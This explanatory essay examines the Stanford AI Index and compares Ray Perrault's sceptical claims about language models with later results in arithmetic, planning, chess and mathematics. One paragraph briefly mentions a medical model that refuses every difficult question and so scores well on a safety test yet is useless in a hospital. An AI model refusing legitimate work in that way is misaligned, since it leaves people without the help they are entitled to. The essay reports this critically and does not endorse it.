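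This affects one of the main findings of the 2026 edition. In their opening message, Gil and Perrault wrote that the leading models were "nearly indistinguishable from one another" and that benchmarks were saturating. The models may look alike because they have similar abilities, or because the tests are too easy to show the differences. Results on harder tests, or on long pieces of real work, would help to decide between these explanations.

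A benchmark can saturate within the year that one edition covers. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, the best performance rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. On OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, success rose from 12% to about 66%. Sajadieh told Kim that models now come close to full marks on some difficult new benchmarks within months. She added that outsiders usually can't check whether the questions, or similar ones, were in a model's training data. A model trained on the questions may score well without being able to solve new problems of the same kind.

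Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects, intended to remain hard as models improved. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude could use tools, which may account for part of the difference, but the progress is still very large.

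Anthropic released that model almost seven months after the 2026 edition came out, and the next edition is due in spring 2027. For most of the year, a reader who treats the Index's best score as current will underestimate what AI can do. The delay matters less for figures that change more slowly, such as the number of graduates. HAI could reduce the problem by updating a few benchmark charts online between editions, as it did with the model counts in April, and by putting a date next to every score.

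For safety, the more serious problem is missing results. Nearly all leading developers publish scores on capability tests, but the Index describes their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks as "spotty". Outsiders can't tell whether a developer ran a test and kept the result private, used a different test, or didn't test at all, so a missing score doesn't mean that a model is unsafe. Developers also have an incentive to publish the results that make their models look good, so an average of the published scores would probably be too favourable.

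Developers are also disclosing less about how they build models. They released 81 of the 102 notable models of 2025 in the revised edition without training code, and only four had fully open-source code. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40. These figures measure openness rather than safety, since a company could publish a great deal about a dangerous model. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find the danger.

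Even complete reporting would not produce a single score for responsible AI. The 2026 edition cites research in which improving one property, such as safety, worsened another, such as accuracy. A medical model that refuses every difficult question may do well on a safety test and be useless in a hospital. Sajadieh told Kim that evaluators should check how accurately and safely a medical model works in a hospital. She also wanted evaluators to publish enough of their methods for outside experts to verify the results, but not every test question, because companies would then train their models to pass.

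### Does the Index forecast?

The Index mainly records the past. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) describes its work as tracking, collating, distilling and visualising data, none of which requires prediction. Readers often extend its charts into the future, which is risky when data for the latest year are incomplete or benchmark scores are close to the maximum.

The Index does publish some predictions by other people. The public opinion chapter of the 2026 edition reports that 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. These figures are good evidence that the two groups disagree, but nobody will be able to say exactly who was right, because there is no agreed threshold for a "positive" effect.

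Epoch AI's projections of when developers will run out of training text are easier to check. The 2024 edition printed two, one that extended the past growth of training datasets and one that adjusted that growth for the computing power likely to be available. Both gave 2024 as the median date for using up high-quality text, with 90% intervals ending in 2025. The 2026 edition instead cites an Epoch AI projection of between 2026 and 2032, under certain assumptions. The earlier estimates therefore seem to have been too early, unless the projections define the supply of text differently. The 2026 edition also mentions leading researchers who say the supply has already run out, but it does not evaluate the 2024 projections.

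The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, by contrast includes predictions for the coming year. Benaich and his colleagues grade them in the next edition, so readers can see how often the predictions were right, although the team members choose what to predict and grade the results themselves.

There is a good argument against the Index making its own predictions. Several members of its steering committee work for AI companies, and a prediction about those companies' products or their competitors could look like advertising. It would be better for the Index to keep printing outside forecasts, but choose ones with a date and a measurable outcome, and report in later editions how they turned out.

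## Perrault's views on language models, compared with later results

Perrault's public comments on language models have been mostly sceptical, and he usually gives examples that others can test. Leading models now pass his favourite test, multiplying two 20-digit numbers, but they are still much weaker at chess than specialised programs. Whether they can reason depends partly on what he meant by "reason".

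In SRI's 2024 article *The Future of AI*, Perrault said that language models make things up and that ChatGPT had got "two or three things very clearly wrong" in a summary of his career. The article also lists a lack of planning and symbolic reasoning among their limits. Perrault was surprised that models still played chess far worse than simple phone programs, although they had undoubtedly trained on a great many games. He thought that ever more expensive training with the same basic algorithms would not solve such fundamental problems. He also called measures of responsible AI essential for policymakers, though developers still report few of them.

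On 17 July 2025, Perrault spoke about the Index on a panel at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. According to Lee, in *USC ISI and Stanford HAI Host 2025 AI Index Panel*, he said that models fail on problems that require applying rules systematically, especially problems that can be any size. He said models trained to reason before answering did slightly better, but broke "a little further along". He also said that a system that can't reason is "not even close" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

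In April 2026, when the latest Index came out, Perrault told SRI that researchers could not have anticipated the pace of the past several years.

### Multiplying two 20-digit numbers

To multiply two 20-digit numbers, the school method multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which makes 400 single-digit products, and then adds them up with carries. One wrong digit makes the answer wrong. If each product is right with probability p and errors are independent, all 400 are right with probability p⁴⁰⁰.

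| Digits in each number | Single-digit products | Chance all are right at 99.9% accuracy each | Chance all are right at 99% accuracy each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 98% | 78% |
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 20 | 400 | 67% | 2% |

Doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the number of single-digit products, so an error rate that hardly matters for short numbers makes a wrong answer likely for long ones. For a 99% chance of getting all 400 products right, a model could make only about one error in 40,000. Perrault said that a trained schoolchild with a pencil would probably get the right answer, but a child who gets each product right 99% of the time would succeed only about 2% of the time without checking.

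The errors of real models are not independent. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that a formula that assumes independence fits the data poorly. In their account, small errors in attention, the mechanism that picks out the relevant earlier text, accumulate over a task, and the model writes a wrong digit when the total error crosses a threshold. Accuracy therefore stays near 100% for short tasks before it falls. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the noise and one for how many wrong answers compete with the right one. It fitted the results well when three models multiplied 7,869 by increasingly long numbers. The percentages in the table illustrate why length matters, but they don't predict how a particular model will do.

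Multiplication is also difficult for a model that writes only the answer. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) explains that each digit of the answer depends on a set of products and on the carry from the digits to its right, so the model has to keep track of many intermediate results. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that small models trained with standard methods had less than 1% accuracy when multiplying two four-digit numbers.

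### What models can multiply now

Perrault's example was a good one when he gave it. In an early round of an informal test, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, OpenAI's o3 was among the best models, but it failed to multiply two nine-digit numbers. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 21% of multiplications right with minimal reasoning and 42% with the maximum. But OpenAI's GPT-5 improved from 14% to 98%, far more than the slight improvement Perrault had described.

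By the autumn of 2026, the leading models could pass his test. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) gave ten language models products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits and sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits, with 20 problems at each length. The models could write out their working, apparently without a calculator. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right. Twenty problems are too few to show perfect reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. But the result is very different from the consistent failure Perrault described.

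Whether a language model can multiply large numbers depends mostly on whether it can write out its working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models can't reliably multiply five-digit numbers without doing so. Perrault allowed the child in his comparison a pencil, so it is fair to let the model write out its steps too.

His more general point, that models still fail on somewhat harder problems, holds for models without tools. The three leading models made all their errors on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol's wrong answers looked like its right ones, so a user would have had no warning. Weaker models fail much sooner. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, solved between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems. They failed mostly because they ran out of room for their working on the longest ones.

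In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small models on multiplication problems of up to three digits by four, which the models had to answer at once. The best model got 61% right. Wrong answers from one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average, and when it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time. These results illustrate Perrault's complaint that "approximate" isn't good enough for such problems.

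His claim about costlier training is harder to test, because he limited it to training with the same basic algorithms. GPT-5's jump from 14% to 98% came from letting the same model reason for longer, which suggests that models can improve without more expensive training. But developers first had to train models to reason this way, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Perrault could call that a new method, though a critic could reply that it is more training of the same kind of network.

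### Handing the calculation to another program

Perrault described a remedy in which the language model calls a symbolic program, which follows exact rules. To answer a question about a database, the model writes a query in SQL, the database runs it, and the model uses the result in its answer. For his multiplication example, the model would only need to copy the two numbers into a calculator, so their length would hardly matter. Bolton and colleagues say that commercial models often do this for large calculations.

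The remaining errors come from the language model. It may fail to call the tool when needed, write the wrong calculation, or misuse the result. Perrault mentioned that fitting the answer back into the overall task is difficult. He agreed with people who want a unified architecture that handles everything, but said that researchers had worked on this for years without success. He did not explain his preference in detail, but the likely attraction is that a single system would not have to translate a problem for another program, and could reason about problems that no available program covers.

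Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, keeps more of the calculation inside the network. A small language model takes three cells of a worksheet at a time, for instance two digits and a carry, and outputs the new digit, the new carry and the next operation. Only 2,446 such views can occur, so Mohsenvand could check them all. A computer-checked proof shows that a model with the right output for every view makes no mistakes in calculations of any length. Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give this guarantee for models that read their own earlier working, as most reasoning models do.

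Sketchpad is still some way from the unified system that Perrault wanted, because ordinary code lays out the worksheet and moves the view, although it never writes a digit of the result. Mohsenvand trained another version to use the worksheet in conversation. Its arithmetic was exact, but it translated about 7% of word problems into the wrong calculation, and it scored 5.8 percentage points below the original model on new school mathematics problems.

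### Planning and chess

Perrault's 2024 comment on planning agreed with that year's AI Index, which reported that AI trailed humans on planning and competition mathematics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares GPT-5 with LAMA, a conventional planning program in the tradition of SRI's STRIPS. Across eight kinds of problem, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 tasks and LAMA solved 204. Language models can now do some planning. But when researchers disguised the structure of the problems, GPT-5's total fell to 152 while LAMA's stayed the same, so GPT-5 seems to rely partly on familiar descriptions.

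His chess comparison has held up better, even though language models have improved a lot. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM CHESS* that most models could not reliably beat an opponent that moved at random. Models not specially trained to reason won 0.7% of these games on average, and lost most of them by failing to follow the instructions for making a move. The strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues rated against a chess engine, o3 on a low reasoning setting, reached about 758 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings.

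Less than a year later, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071. The two papers use rating scales from different websites, so the 1,400-point gain is only approximate, but it is clearly very large. A median grandmaster, rated 2,730, would still be expected to score about 95% against Gemini, and the best chess engines are stronger than any human. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

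Bhaskar and colleagues also connected a small language model to a specialised chess network, and the language model then played at a rating of 2,697. It reads the network's internal representations directly, which is closer to a unified system than a model that calls a chess engine for a move. It plays less well than the chess network does on its own.

### What counts as reasoning

A dispute over Shojaee and colleagues' *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) concerns a similar question. They suggested that language models' reasoning collapses once a puzzle passes a certain complexity. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

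Raju and Netrapalli repeated the puzzle with ten disks and told the models which disk to move at each step, so the models did not have to work out a solution. Accuracy still collapsed, following the curve their formula predicts for accumulated small errors. They concluded that the models had not failed to reason. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which develops two of the three models they tested, but the experiment shows that accuracy can collapse even when the solution is known.

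Perrault described reasoning problems as those that require applying rules systematically. By that definition, the collapse is a failure of reasoning whatever its cause, because the models had the rule and did not keep applying it. Others use "reasoning" to mean working out how to solve an unfamiliar problem. In that sense, a slip on the five-hundredth move is little evidence of poor reasoning, since even a good mathematician can make mistakes in arithmetic.

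Language models have become very good at solving unfamiliar problems in mathematics. In July 2025, the month of Perrault's remarks, Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the time limit. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the method is in dispute, but a computer has checked the proof, which would fail if any necessary step were wrong.

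These results contradict the broad claim that language models fail on reasoning problems. They leave standing the narrower claim that, without tools, the models can't reliably apply a rule to inputs of any length. People can't do that either, so it is a poor reason to say that a system is far from general intelligence. Multiplying long numbers correctly is also weak evidence that a system is intelligent. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with only 321 parameters, or adjustable numbers, that perfectly multiplies numbers up to 683 times as long as those it trained on.

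The 2026 Index has better evidence that AI's abilities are still uneven. In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right about half the time, compared with about 90% for humans. When models were wrong, their median error was one to three hours, while people's was three minutes. Stanford HAI cites research attributing the errors to how models combine visual cues, so this is weak evidence about reasoning. But an AI with the full range of human abilities should be able to read a clock. Perrault's conclusion that the models of 2025 were not AGI was therefore reasonable, though "not even close" is harder to defend after models' results in mathematics the following year.

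Perrault's own example gives some support to his April 2026 remark about the pace of change. Leading models went from failing long multiplication to passing his test in about fifteen months, and in July 2025 he gave no sign of expecting it. But this shows only that Perrault did not foresee the change. To show that researchers could not have foreseen it, he would need to compare their earlier predictions with what happened, and the Index has not kept that kind of record.
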